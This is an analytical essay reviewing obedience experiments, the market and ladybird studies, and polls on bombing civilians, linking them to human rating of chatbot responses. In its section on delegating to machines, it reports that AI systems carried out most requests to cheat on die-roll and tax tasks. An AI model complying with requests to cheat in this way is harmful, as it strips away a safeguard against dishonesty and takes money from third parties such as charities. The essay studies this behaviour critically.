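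The 1963 version fits this pattern, even though the learner never spoke. Nobody stopped before the learner first pounded on the wall, at 300 volts. Five men then refused to go further, and four more stopped after the next shock. In both cases, the first objection seems to have influenced people more than the voltage.

Packer concludes that those who refused thought the learner's right to leave outweighed the experimenter's orders. If so, part of what looks like harm aversion is respect for someone's refusal to take part, which would not protect people who can't object because they are absent or don't know what is happening. But the evidence is mixed. In another version, the learner agreed to take part only if he could leave whenever he wanted. In that version, 40% went to the end, compared with 62.5% in the standard one, but Haslam and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of his condition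 from chance.

### Experiments that end at 150 volts

Few ethics committees would now allow Milgram's full procedure. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a shorter one, which ended once participants had shown whether they would continue after the learner first asked to be released, at 150 volts. Burger chose that point because most of Milgram's participants who passed it went on to the maximum, 450 volts. In Milgram's version where the learner mentioned heart trouble, 33 of 40 participants continued past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) reached 450.

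Of Burger's 40 participants in the main condition, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's experiment. In another condition, the participant first saw a fellow teacher refuse. Arthur Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that this did not significantly reduce obedience. This does not necessarily contradict Milgram's finding that only 10% went to the end when two fellow teachers refused, because Burger used one refuser and his procedure ended too early to show whether people would have stopped later.

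A research group in Poland led by Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb has used similar short procedures. In a study they published in 2017, 90% of 80 people pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. They have since varied who gives the orders and why:

- In *Authority Knows No Gender* (Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero, 2025), 88% obeyed a female experimenter and 90% a male one.
- Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, compared a university with another setting, and a scientific study with a marketing test. Neither difference significantly affected obedience, which supports the sceptical view of Milgram's Bridgeport result.
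- Grzyb and Doliński (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, had some participants teach the learner for about eight minutes before testing him. Of these, 77.5% pressed all ten switches, compared with 90% of those who only tested him.

The difference in the teaching experiment could be due to chance, since there were only 40 people in each group. But the experimenter had to urge people more often if they had taught the learner, which is less likely to be due to chance. A few minutes of working together may make people more reluctant without making many of them refuse.

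Because Burger stopped at 150 volts, the most important figure, the share of participants who would have gone on to the end, is unknown. If 79% of those willing to continue past 150 volts had done so, as in Milgram's experiment, the share would have been about 55%. But that estimate assumes people today would behave as 33 men did in the early 1960s, and Burger's data are consistent with any figure from zero to 70%.

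The problem is worse in the teaching experiment, because Grzyb and Doliński removed the learner's demand for release in order to reduce distress. The last switch participants pressed was the one after which Milgram's learner first asked to leave, so they never had to decide whether to ignore such a request. The 90% figure is the share of participants who reached the point where refusals usually begin. It is not comparable with Burger's 70%, let alone Milgram's 65%.

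The newer studies also differ from Milgram's in who takes part and what the experimenters promise them. Grzyb and Doliński turned away people who seemed likely to handle stress badly, and told the rest at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay. The screening may have removed some people who would have refused, while the promise should have made refusing easier. The results are good evidence that people still give moderate shocks when an experimenter asks them to, but they don't show how many would go to 450 volts.

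### Why people continued

Milgram eventually concluded in a 1974 book that people under authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel responsible for what they do. This would explain how participants could be visibly distressed and still continue.

Participants' later answers only weakly support Milgram's explanation that they felt like mere instruments of the experimenter. People who felt that way should have assigned him nearly all the responsibility, but according to Grzyb and Doliński, those who obeyed to the end assigned him only slightly more than they assigned themselves. Grzyb and Doliński, who defend Milgram's explanation, reply that participants answered after the experiment and may have felt differently while operating the shock machine.

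The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of the synthesis) proposed a different explanation, engaged followership, in which people continue because they identify with the experimenter and believe that science is a worthy cause. Reicher and Haslam point out that the earlier prompts, which were requests for cooperation or appeals to the needs of the experiment, often worked. The last one, the only direct order, failed every time. Blindly obedient people should have responded to an order at least as well as to a request.

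Grzyb and Doliński argue that the last prompt failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants could withdraw at any time. This explanation fits their own experiments better than Milgram's, since his 1963 description mentions only a promise about the money. Their other objections are stronger. Experts consulted by Reicher and Haslam's team thought that participants in one of Milgram's best-known versions would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet about two-thirds of those participants went to the end. People also obeyed just as much in a marketing test, with no scientific cause to serve.

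In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar tested engaged followership in an experiment where the victims were not actors. Seventy people in Ghent took turns receiving 64 orders to give another participant a real, mildly painful shock, and watched the victim's hand twitch on a screen whenever they obeyed. About 50 refused more than five times. Those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as those who did not. But the researchers chose a sample size for detecting a very large effect, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

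A simpler explanation is that people find it hard to defy someone to their face. Grzyb and Doliński cite a 2024 analysis in which Künstler divided Milgram's versions by whether participants had to confront the experimenter to stop. On average, 55% went to the end where stopping required a confrontation, compared with 11% where it did not. Milgram's results were already well known when Künstler sorted the versions, so the analysis is not an independent test, but the explanation fits the low figures well when the experimenter left or let participants choose the shock level.

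### Did they believe in the shocks?

All these explanations assume that participants thought they were hurting someone. Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, they did. On average, they rated the painfulness of the last shocks at 13.42 on a 14-point scale.

In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, Gina Perry and colleagues discuss an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. They report that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. If belief made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in a hundred.

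PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) also describes recordings of 91 conversations held right after the sessions. Most of those who obeyed said they continued because they believed the learner was not really being harmed. If their accounts are accurate, the share of participants who knowingly chose serious harm was well below 65%.

We should be careful about taking it at face value, though. A participant who went up to 450 volts despite the man's screams has a strong motive to say, and perhaps to believe, that he never thought the shocks were real. The trembling and sweating are hard to explain if most people saw through the deception. Participants may also have believed that the shocks hurt but that a university would not let anyone be seriously harmed. The experimenter encouraged this belief by telling those who worried about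 injury that there would be no permanent damage.

Fewer people continued when they had to hold the learner's hand down, but this doesn't settle the question either, because his suffering may have been more upsetting at close range or more convincing. Doubt probably raised Milgram's percentages by some unknown amount, which would make them upper limits on the share of people who would knowingly do the same harm.

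### What happened on the recordings

In 2026 David Kaposi and David Sumeghy published an analysis of recordings of 136 sessions from four versions of Milgram's experiment that were close to the standard one. They checked whether participants followed the memory test's procedure (Petrova, 2026, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*). For each shock, the participant was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer.

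None of the people who went to 450 volts followed this procedure throughout. On average, they broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, by skipping a step or performing one in a way that defeated its purpose. People who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

Timing could explain part of that gap. Everyone made fewer mistakes early on, when the learner was quiet, and a larger share of the sequences from those who later refused came from that period. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, reports a comparison that largely avoids this problem. When the learner protested, people who went to the end read the next question over his cries 28.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% for those who later refused, and the obedient group did so more at every stage of his protests. The learner was unlikely to answer correctly if he couldn't hear the question,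 so talking over him made another shock almost certain.

These findings are hardest to explain with engaged followership. A person who continues for the sake of science has a reason to run the memory test properly, yet the people who followed its procedure most closely were those who later refused to continue. Seven of them made no procedural mistakes before refusing. Supporters of the theory could reply that committed people can still perform badly under stress, but then commitment to the experiment explains less of what participants did.

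The agentic state is a slightly better explanation. It predicts that participants would obediently follow the whole procedure, which the experimenter had told them at the start to follow exactly. However, he urged them on when they hesitated to give a shock and rarely intervened when they neglected the test, so people who were trying to do what he wanted could reasonably have concluded that he cared only about the shocks.

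The recordings are harder to reconcile with a simple account of disbelief. Someone who thought the learner was acting would have had little reason to take the memory test seriously, which fits the carelessness. But someone who believed the screams were real might also have rushed through the questions to get the ordeal over with. Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that the recordings provide no direct evidence of motives.

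They interpret the experimenter's silence as a form of coercion. The stated rules had broken down, but participants were still expected to give more shocks. In *‘Please continue’*, Kaposi similarly argues that even the experimenter's polite requests were a kind of violence against the participants. That seems to stretch the word "violence" too far, since participants could leave and many did. Good evidence supports the more modest claim that an authority can get people to continue by letting everything except the harm lapse.

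### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Each session of Milgram's experiment lasted less than an hour and nobody died, so it may reveal little about atrocities. Historians have studied one case in which men had an explicit chance to refuse. On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, outside the Polish village of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, Trapp told them that they had to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and elderly people, but he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

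In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning used the interrogation records of 210 former members of the battalion to reconstruct what followed. About a dozen men, or between 2% and 3%, accepted the offer. Others hid, slipped away, or asked for different duties once the killing had begun. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of shooting. The rest, at least 80%, kept shooting until about 1,500 people were dead.

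None of these men could have thought the harm was fake, and they killed at close range, each walking into the forest beside the person he was about to shoot. In Milgram's experiments, closeness had cut the share of participants who obeyed to the end to between 30% and 40%. At Józefów it did not prevent most of the men from killing, though many were distressed and some stopped because of it.

Browning thinks pressure from comrades mattered more than Trapp's authority. The men had only moments to decide, in front of everyone, and stepping forward meant leaving an ugly job to the others. Many of those who refused later described themselves as too weak to kill, which let them avoid criticising the men who had killed. Milgram's versions with fellow teachers are only loosely comparable, but the low number who stepped forward makes sense if nearly everyone was waiting to see what the others would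 do.

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but reached a very different conclusion. He argues that the men killed because German culture had taught them that Jews deserved to die, and that few accepted Trapp's offer because few objected to the task. He notes that men later volunteered to search for Jews in hiding, and were often crueller than their orders required. He gives little weight to the men's claims of reluctance because they were speaking to prosecutors.

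Browning accepts that antisemitism was widespread and that some men killed eagerly, but doubts that antisemitism explains the behavior of the whole battalion. He points to 14 members from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in German political culture. The other men's testimony gives no sign that the Luxembourgers behaved differently, but the group was small and a difference could have gone unmentioned.

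The dispute resembles the one between the agentic state and engaged followership. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) cites research on Nazi officials, including Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to death camps, as evidence that perpetrators believed in what they were doing and showed initiative. That is persuasive for officials like Eichmann. In a battalion of reservists, conviction and conformity probably both played a part and would have reinforced each other, because a man who already despised the victims had less reason to risk his comrades' contempt by refusing to take part. The offer to withdraw did little to protect the people of Józefów, whichever motive mattered more.

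In Milgram's laboratory, much smaller changes reversed a majority. With the learner in the next room, 25 of 40 people went to the end, compared with 16 of 40 when the learner was in the same room. Across all the arrangements, the share ranged from 2.5%, when people chose the shock level themselves, to 92.5%, when they helped while someone else pressed the switches. A person who rates an AI system's answers is in some ways like the people in both of these arrangements, since nobody orders them to prefer a harmful answer, but something else will carry it out if they do.

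## Markets, delegation and distance: experiments on shared or remote responsibility

When Milgram had someone else press the switches, participants no longer gave the shocks themselves, they shared the blame, and they could tell themselves the shocks would happen without them. Later experiments have tried to study such conditions separately, using markets, computer programs and video links.

### A mouse's life for €10

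In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people in Bonn money for agreeing to the death of a healthy laboratory mouse. Participants first saw a video of mice slowly suffocating in poisonous gas. If they turned the money down, the researchers bought the mouse and looked after it. Laboratories had bred the mice for research, no longer needed them, and would have killed them all without the experiment. Participants learned this only afterwards.

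Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 or save a mouse. Others bargained in pairs, in which the researchers gave the seller a mouse. If the buyer and seller agreed on a price, they divided €20 and the mouse died. In a larger market, seven buyers and nine sellers made offers to one another. Both markets ran for ten rounds, and the researchers carried out the result of one round chosen at random.

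In Falk and Szech's experiment, 57 of 124 people who decided alone (46%) accepted a mouse's death for €10. Among sellers trading in pairs, 26 of 36 (72%) accepted it for €10 or less, as did 76% of the 54 sellers in a larger market. Falk and Szech found only small differences between individuals and markets when people chose among morally neutral goods, and they concluded that trading tends to lower people's moral standards.

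Deckers, Falk and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Homo Moralis* and found that men were 13 percentage points more likely than women to accept the death. If that gap applied to the people who decided alone, and half of them were men, about 52% of the men and 39% of the women would have taken the €10. A majority vote would then have approved the deaths if only the men had voted, but not if only the women had.

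### Trade or repetition

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that Falk and Szech applied the word "market" to the wrong group of participants. Most shoppers accept or refuse a fixed price, like the participants who decided alone, and rarely haggle over a sum that both sides know in advance. On this view, the experiment reflects well on markets. Their point about the word is fair, but it doesn't explain why so many more people accepted a mouse's death when they bargained.

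Breyer and Weimann also count dead mice instead of willing people. By that measure the difference almost disappears, because 45.9% of the mice died when people decided alone and 47.7% when they bargained in pairs. Falk and Szech reply that far fewer mice should have died when people bargained in pairs, because both people had to agree. If 45.9% of people accept €10 or less, both members of a pair will do so only 21% of the time.

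However, two people can reach a deal even if one of them wants more than €10. Someone who would settle for €4 can offer a reluctant partner €16. Only pairs where both people want more than €10 can never agree, and they make up about 29% of all pairs (0.541 × 0.541). The share of pairs that could make a deal is therefore between 21% and 71%. Since 47.7% is near the middle of that range, we can't tell from the number of dead mice whether bargaining made people more willing to accept the deaths.

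Breyer and Weimann's most serious objection is that several things changed at once. Two people decided instead of one, they negotiated the price, and they played ten rounds instead of one, each with a 10% chance of counting. Falk and Szech also classified each seller by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so someone who refuses €10 nine times out of ten still has a 65% chance of accepting it at least once in ten rounds.

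*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of trade from the effect of repetition. The researchers told students in Zurich that 60 Swiss francs would go towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India, unless the students took up to 20 francs for themselves and a partner. Some students bargained with their partner over how to split the 20 francs. Others decided which splits they would accept, and their partner had no say.

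Falk and Szech had compared one solo decision with ten rounds of bargaining. Bartling and colleagues added the two missing combinations, a single round of bargaining and ten rounds of deciding alone. The table gives the share of students who gave up the donation for 10 francs or less, again judged by their lowest price in any round:

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
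| Bargaining with a partner | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The original gap reappears between the top left and the bottom right, but repetition explains nearly all of it. Trade made almost no difference in a single round, and the five-point difference over ten rounds could easily be due to chance.

The share of students who accepted 10 francs or less stayed about the same from round to round, so repetition did not make them steadily more callous. Of the 98 students who decided alone ten times, 41 never changed their price, and 41.5% of those accepted 10 francs or less, in line with the students who decided once. Of the 57 who did change their price, 51 accepted 10 francs or less at least once, but only 24 did so every time.

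Much of the rise therefore comes from counting occasional lapses. Repetition seems to have had some real effect too, because 57% of the students who decided alone ten times had a median price of 10 francs or less. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treat a generous choice in one round as a licence for a selfish one in another. The small chance that any one round would count may also have made a selfish choice feel less serious.

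The magazine The Psychologist describes an experiment by Martens and Kosloff in which people killed more insects in a second round than in the first, but only if they believed the insects were really dying. Martens and Kosloff think people become desensitised and want to justify what they have already done.

Taking money that would otherwise go to charity is a mild harm, and some people may not see it as harm at all. But when Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other students, 61 expected most people to call taking the full 20 francs socially inappropriate. The students in Zurich evidently knew the norm, yet about two in five of those who decided once were willing to break it for 10 francs or less.

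Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule out markets eroding moral standards in other settings. Deckers and colleagues cite work by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman in which moral standards fell further when traders could exchange several units instead of one.

### One question, 45 experiments

Markets also make people compete, which might affect behaviour separately from trade. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, about 400 to each, and to conditions with or without competition.

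The teams designed very different tests. One paid people for every puzzle they said they had solved, and in the competitive version added a bonus for reporting more than a rival. Another gave £10 to the best performer in a group of 25, then asked everyone how much of 50p they would donate to charity. Just over half of the experiments measured cheating, and most of the rest measured generosity, so the results are better evidence about moral behaviour in general than about harm.

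On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who had to compete would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference.

The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of designs like these. Of the 45 experiments, seven found that competition made behaviour worse, two found that it made behaviour better, and 36 found no clear effect.

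Someone who ran just one such experiment could expect a result anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308. Even with unlimited participants, the range would only narrow to between −0.415 and 0.246. The teams' ratings of one another's designs did not predict the results, so choosing the highest-rated design in advance would not have helped.

A modest effect from a single experiment is therefore weak evidence, even if the experiment is large and careful. Bigger differences deserve more trust. Falk and Szech's gap survived the switch from mice to leprosy patients, but their explanation for it did not hold up. A new experiment can reproduce a result along with the flaw that caused it, so varying the number of rounds revealed more than repeating the same comparison would have.

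### Telling a machine what you want

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Americans saw ten rolls of a die and, for each roll, earned the number reported in cents. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple computer program report for them. They told the program what to do in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each possible roll, choose one of three sets of example reports to train it on, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The more loosely people could express what they wanted, the fewer of them were honest:

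| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting them personally | 95% |
| Writing exact rules for the program | about 75% |
| Choosing examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Setting a goal for the program | about 15% |

In a second study, people could choose whether to use the program, and the results were almost the same among those who did. The scoring behind the 15% figure seems rather strict, because only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how much people inflated the rolls, so strict scoring cannot explain the whole pattern.

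The researchers think vague instructions spare people the discomfort of spelling out a lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly deny what they are doing, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program.

In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and an AI system. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the AI.

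But the AI systems were much more willing to cheat when asked. Across this task and a similar one about tax, human assistants carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI systems, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% to 95%. These systems are now several generations old, and the rates may be quite different for current ones. Still, delegating a task to a machine instead of a person can remove a safeguard, which is the chance that a human assistant will refuse to cheat.

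Köbis and colleagues measured cheating, not physical harm. The tax task came closest to harm because hiding income took money from the Red Cross, which received 35% of the income people declared. On average, people wanted human assistants to declare 85.0% of their earnings and AI systems to declare 82.9%. That difference would cost the Red Cross less than a cent per dollar earned. People who let a program cheat researchers out of a few cents might well refuse to give it a goal that could get someone hurt.

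### Killing from another room

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* quotes the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's view that it is hardest to be cruel to someone we touch, easier if we only see them, and easiest if we neither see nor hear them. The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2017 by asking students in California to try out a machine for grinding up ladybirds.

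Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment in which 317 students each had to kill at least two of ten ladybirds with a machine, which was actually a convincing fake. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from a different room and watched by video. Those in a different room chose to kill more. Some of them believed the machine was on the other side of the country, but this made no significant difference. In CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), Rutchick said his team had picked ladybirds "because everyone likes ladybugs".

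Rutchick and several others have since repeated the experiment. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) reports a main analysis of 205 students, who were required to kill two ladybirds and free to spare eight more. Those in the same room as the machine killed an average of 4.37 of the eight (55%), and those in another room killed 4.96 (62%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

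The students in another room did feel less bad about it, rating their negative feelings at 5.06 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 in the same room. The 2017 experiment had found the reverse, a clear difference in killing but not in feelings. Both measures differed in the same direction in both experiments, so distance may well have a small effect on killing. The second experiment was too small to settle this, because Katz and colleagues had planned it to detect an effect about twice as large as the one they found.

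Katz and colleagues suggest that distance reduces people's distress, which leads them to kill more ladybirds. Students who reported less distress did kill more, but they reported it only after they had finished. Some of them may have cared less about ladybirds from the start.

The participants were mostly young American students asked to kill insects for a supposedly useful purpose, so the results are weak evidence about killing people. They do show how readily these students followed a mild instruction. Of the 219 who came to the laboratory for the second experiment, only four left before the killing began. The other 215 (98%) went ahead, although ten of them later turned out not to have believed that the ladybirds were dying.

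### Separating the mechanisms

Four things could weaken people's restraint in these experiments: sharing responsibility, thinking someone else will do the harm anyway, not seeing the victim, and being able to give vague instructions.

Bartling and colleagues' single-round experiment is a fairly good test of shared responsibility. The money and the donation were the same whether people decided alone or had to agree with a partner, and almost the same share of people chose the money in both cases. With about 100 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 14 percentage points in either direction. Deciding with a partner is also a mild form of shared responsibility, because either person could still save the donation by refusing to agree. People might feel much less responsible in a crowd of thousands.

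The thought that someone else will do it anyway makes sense only if refusing changes little. When Falk and Szech paired one seller with one buyer, a seller who refused to trade saved a mouse. In their larger market, the buyer could turn to another seller, so refusing might only have changed which mouse died. Yet the share accepting a death for €10 or less was only four percentage points higher in the larger market, a gap that could be due to chance. Sellers also accepted much lower prices there, but competition among nine sellers for seven buyers would probably have lowered prices regardless of how sellers felt about killing mice.

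Other evidence suggests this excuse does matter. Deckers and colleagues list several experiments in which people behaved worse when they felt less sure their own choice would decide the outcome.

The ladybird experiments test the effect of being in the same room as the machine. They don't isolate the effect of seeing the victim, because the students in another room could still watch and hear the machine. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes a small study by Federica Alfeo and colleagues that comes closer to isolating that effect. The researchers showed 46 people a computer version of the footbridge dilemma in which the action was always to pull a lever and only the apparent distance to the victim changed. People sacrificed the victim more often when the victim looked farther away, though they knew nobody would really die.

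Researchers more directly tested the effect of seeing the victim in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*. Participants gave shocks to a computer-generated woman who either sat in view or stayed hidden and communicated by text. They knew she was not real, but those who could see her were more stressed. Some of Milgram's participants trembled and still kept giving shocks, so the added stress is only indirect evidence that people would do more harm to a victim they can't see.

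The clearest evidence is that people cheat more when they can give vague instructions. All three groups who used the program in Köbis and colleagues' first study could earn the same money by cheating, and they differed mainly in how explicitly they had to ask for it. About 75% were honest in the group that had to be most explicit, 50% in the next group, and 15% in the group that could be vaguest. Delegating the task also seems to matter, because fewer people were honest when they wrote exact rules for the program than when they reported the die rolls themselves, a difference Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

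A person who compares two chatbot responses usually works under most of these conditions. Many other people rate responses too, anyone a response might hurt is out of sight, and the rater never has to write down a rule such as "help people humiliate their friends". The experimental group whose task was closest to the rater's chose examples to train the program, and half of that group was dishonest. Raters also make many comparisons, so they have many chances to lapse.

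One rater's choice rarely decides the outcome, either. If a rater and 100 other people vote on two responses, and each of the others is equally likely to choose either one, the rater's vote breaks a tie only about 8% of the time. If each of the others has a 60% chance of choosing the harmful response, that falls to about 1%. Preference learning is slightly different because every choice can shift the scores a little, but a rater never sees that happen.

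None of these experiments, however, tested people who rate chatbot responses. Participants who accepted a mouse's death or misreported a die roll earned money by doing so, while a rater usually gains nothing from choosing the harmful response. Distance and vagueness can weaken a person's restraint, but they don't create a reason to want harm. A rater would need some other reason, perhaps sympathy with an angry user or a belief that the victim deserves it.

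## Opinion surveys on bombing civilians, torture and punishment

Pollsters have often asked about victims whom respondents may blame, such as enemy civilians, captured fighters and criminals. Nobody pays or orders respondents to endorse harm, so polls are more similar to chatbot rating tasks than the shock and mouse-selling experiments are.

### A hypothetical war with Iran

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave a representative sample of Americans a choice modelled on the one their government faced in 1945. In a fictional news story, Iran responds to US sanctions by attacking an American warship, Congress declares war, and more than 10,000 American troops die. The president can invade, which would kill another 20,000, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

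In one group, 56% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians over the invasion, and in another, 67% preferred a conventional strike that would kill the same number (*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 2020). Either strike would kill five civilians for every soldier it saved, whereas the trolley problem involves killing one person to save five. More people preferred the invasion to the strike only when a nuclear strike would kill 2 million (Preble, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, 2017).

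Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the strike anyway. In every version, at least 59% said they would. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports 60% approval for the strike that would kill 2 million. Since fewer than half preferred that strike, at least one person in ten must have approved of it without preferring it. If a developer used these people as annotators, they would choose the invasion when asked which action was better, but would still say yes when asked whether the strike was acceptable.

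Another version added the option of a peace deal under which Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, would lose his political power but remain a spiritual leader and escape prosecution for war crimes. According to Preble, 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% chose to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon, although the deal would have saved both the civilians and the troops.

Preble attributes this to a hunger for vengeance. That is probably right for many of these respondents, though some may have doubted that the deal would hold. People who believed in retribution or approved of the death penalty were more likely to support nuclear strikes. A large majority of those who favoured the strikes also said that Iranians shared responsibility for the attack because they had not overthrown their government. These supporters seem to have wanted to punish someone and extended the blame to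 the people the strikes would kill.

The share of Americans who wished the United States had quickly dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender fell from 22.7% in November 1945 to 2.9% in 2015. A wish for vengeance can fade, but the Iran results suggest that a new enemy could quickly revive it.

### Changing the question

In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Montgomery repeated part of the experiment and varied the questions. They surveyed 2,500 Americans about bombing an Iranian city, again with 100,000 civilians and 20,000 troops at stake. With the original wording, 57% leaned towards the strike. Support fell to 46% when people first had to say whether attacking civilians is wrong (results described in *Americans to Trump*, OpenGlobalRights).

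Another group could say in their own words what they would do as president. Only 34% chose the strike, and nearly half rejected both options, often proposing to negotiate, withdraw or bomb only military targets. Among people who knew that attacking civilians is illegal, 45% preferred the strike, compared with 72% of those who got this wrong. This gap is weaker evidence than the others, because people who care about civilians may be more likely to learn the law.

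Surveys can also weaken the norm they measure. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) found in *Breaking Bad?* that asking people for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of the legal rules. According to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter works, people were much more likely to call bombing civilians legal right after considering the Iran story.

The range widens further when the question is more general. For *People on War* (2016), the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned a survey of 17,762 people in 16 countries. The survey asked whether combatants who attack to weaken the enemy should attack civilians too, or avoid them as much as possible. Only 9% of Americans said combatants should attack civilians too.

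| Question put to Americans | Share choosing harm |
|---|---|
| Should combatants attack civilians as well as enemy combatants? (ICRC) | 9% |
| What would you do as president? (Carpenter and Montgomery) | 34% |
| Nuclear strike, invasion or peace deal? (Sagan and Valentino) | 40% |
| Strike or ground war, after a question about ethics? (Carpenter and Montgomery) | 46% |
| Nuclear strike or invasion? (Sagan and Valentino) | 56% |
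| Strike or ground war, original wording? (Carpenter and Montgomery) | 57% |
| Would you approve a nuclear strike that killed 2 million? (Sagan and Valentino) | about 60% |
| Conventional strike or invasion? (Sagan and Valentino) | 67% |

These surveys used different samples in different years, so the smaller gaps mean little. But sampling cannot explain a range from 9% to 67% within one country.

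The two research teams disagree about which question best predicts what Americans would support in a real war. Carpenter and Montgomery argue that a public debate would include much discussion of law and morality, as their ethics question did. Sagan and Valentino reply in effect that a short news story can't recreate the urgency and anger of 1945, so their own figures may be too low. Both points are reasonable. A government that wanted to bomb a city could also present the choice as a stark one between its own troops and foreigners.

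The forced-choice version is more relevant to preference learning, because annotators usually have to pick one of two responses even if they dislike both. If a model started out evenly balanced and was trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 on these answers, 57% of which favored the strike, it would recommend the strike about 94% of the time. If every annotator had first answered a question about ethics, the model would recommend it about 17% of the time.

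### Other countries and other countries' bombs

Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons or target civilians. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing, the British were the least, and the French and Americans were in between. In each country, a majority or close to one would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than conventional weapons. Support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose, which suggests that people gave foreign lives some weight. Lawfare, a national security website, reports majority or near-majority support for nuclear strikes in China too. Lauren Sukin and colleagues likewise conclude that people do not hold categorical views about nuclear weapons.

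Some surveys have found more reluctance. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz, 2024) cites a study by Sukin in which most Americans and South Koreans opposed being the first to use nuclear weapons against Russia or North Korea. Schwartz points out that Russia and North Korea could strike back with nuclear weapons. Respondents may have opposed a first strike more to protect themselves than to spare the enemy's civilians.

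Schwartz tested whether people object to nuclear attacks in general or only to attacks by countries they don't identify with. In three experiments in the United States and one in India, he varied which country launched the strike. People were about as likely to support a strike by an ally or partner as one by their own government, and considered it about as moral. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports, for example, that Americans supported an attack on Iran equally whether Israel or the United States carried it out.

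Support was lower when the attacker was neither an ally nor a partner, including when the attack used conventional weapons. Schwartz explains this with Fiske and Rai's theory that people often see violence as a duty to those they have relationships with. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people trust a friendly government to have good reasons. Either way, people's approval of the same killing depends partly on who does it, so a pool of people from one alliance would excuse attacks that a pool from another would condemn.

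### Torture, in two wordings

The ICRC survey asked about torture in two ways. The first question was whether torture is wrong or just part of war, and 66% called it wrong. The second was whether a captured enemy combatant can be tortured to obtain important military information. Only 48% said no, while 36% said yes and the rest did not know or would not answer. The table shows how much the answers varied:

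| Country | Torture is part of war | A captured combatant can be tortured |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 38% | 70% |
| Israel | 38% | 50% |
| United States | 33% | 46% |
| Iraq | 30% | 44% |
| Afghanistan | 16% | 39% |
| Palestine | 52% | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 19% | 26% |
| Switzerland | 12% | 18% |
| China | 24% | 15% |
| Yemen | 0% | 0% |

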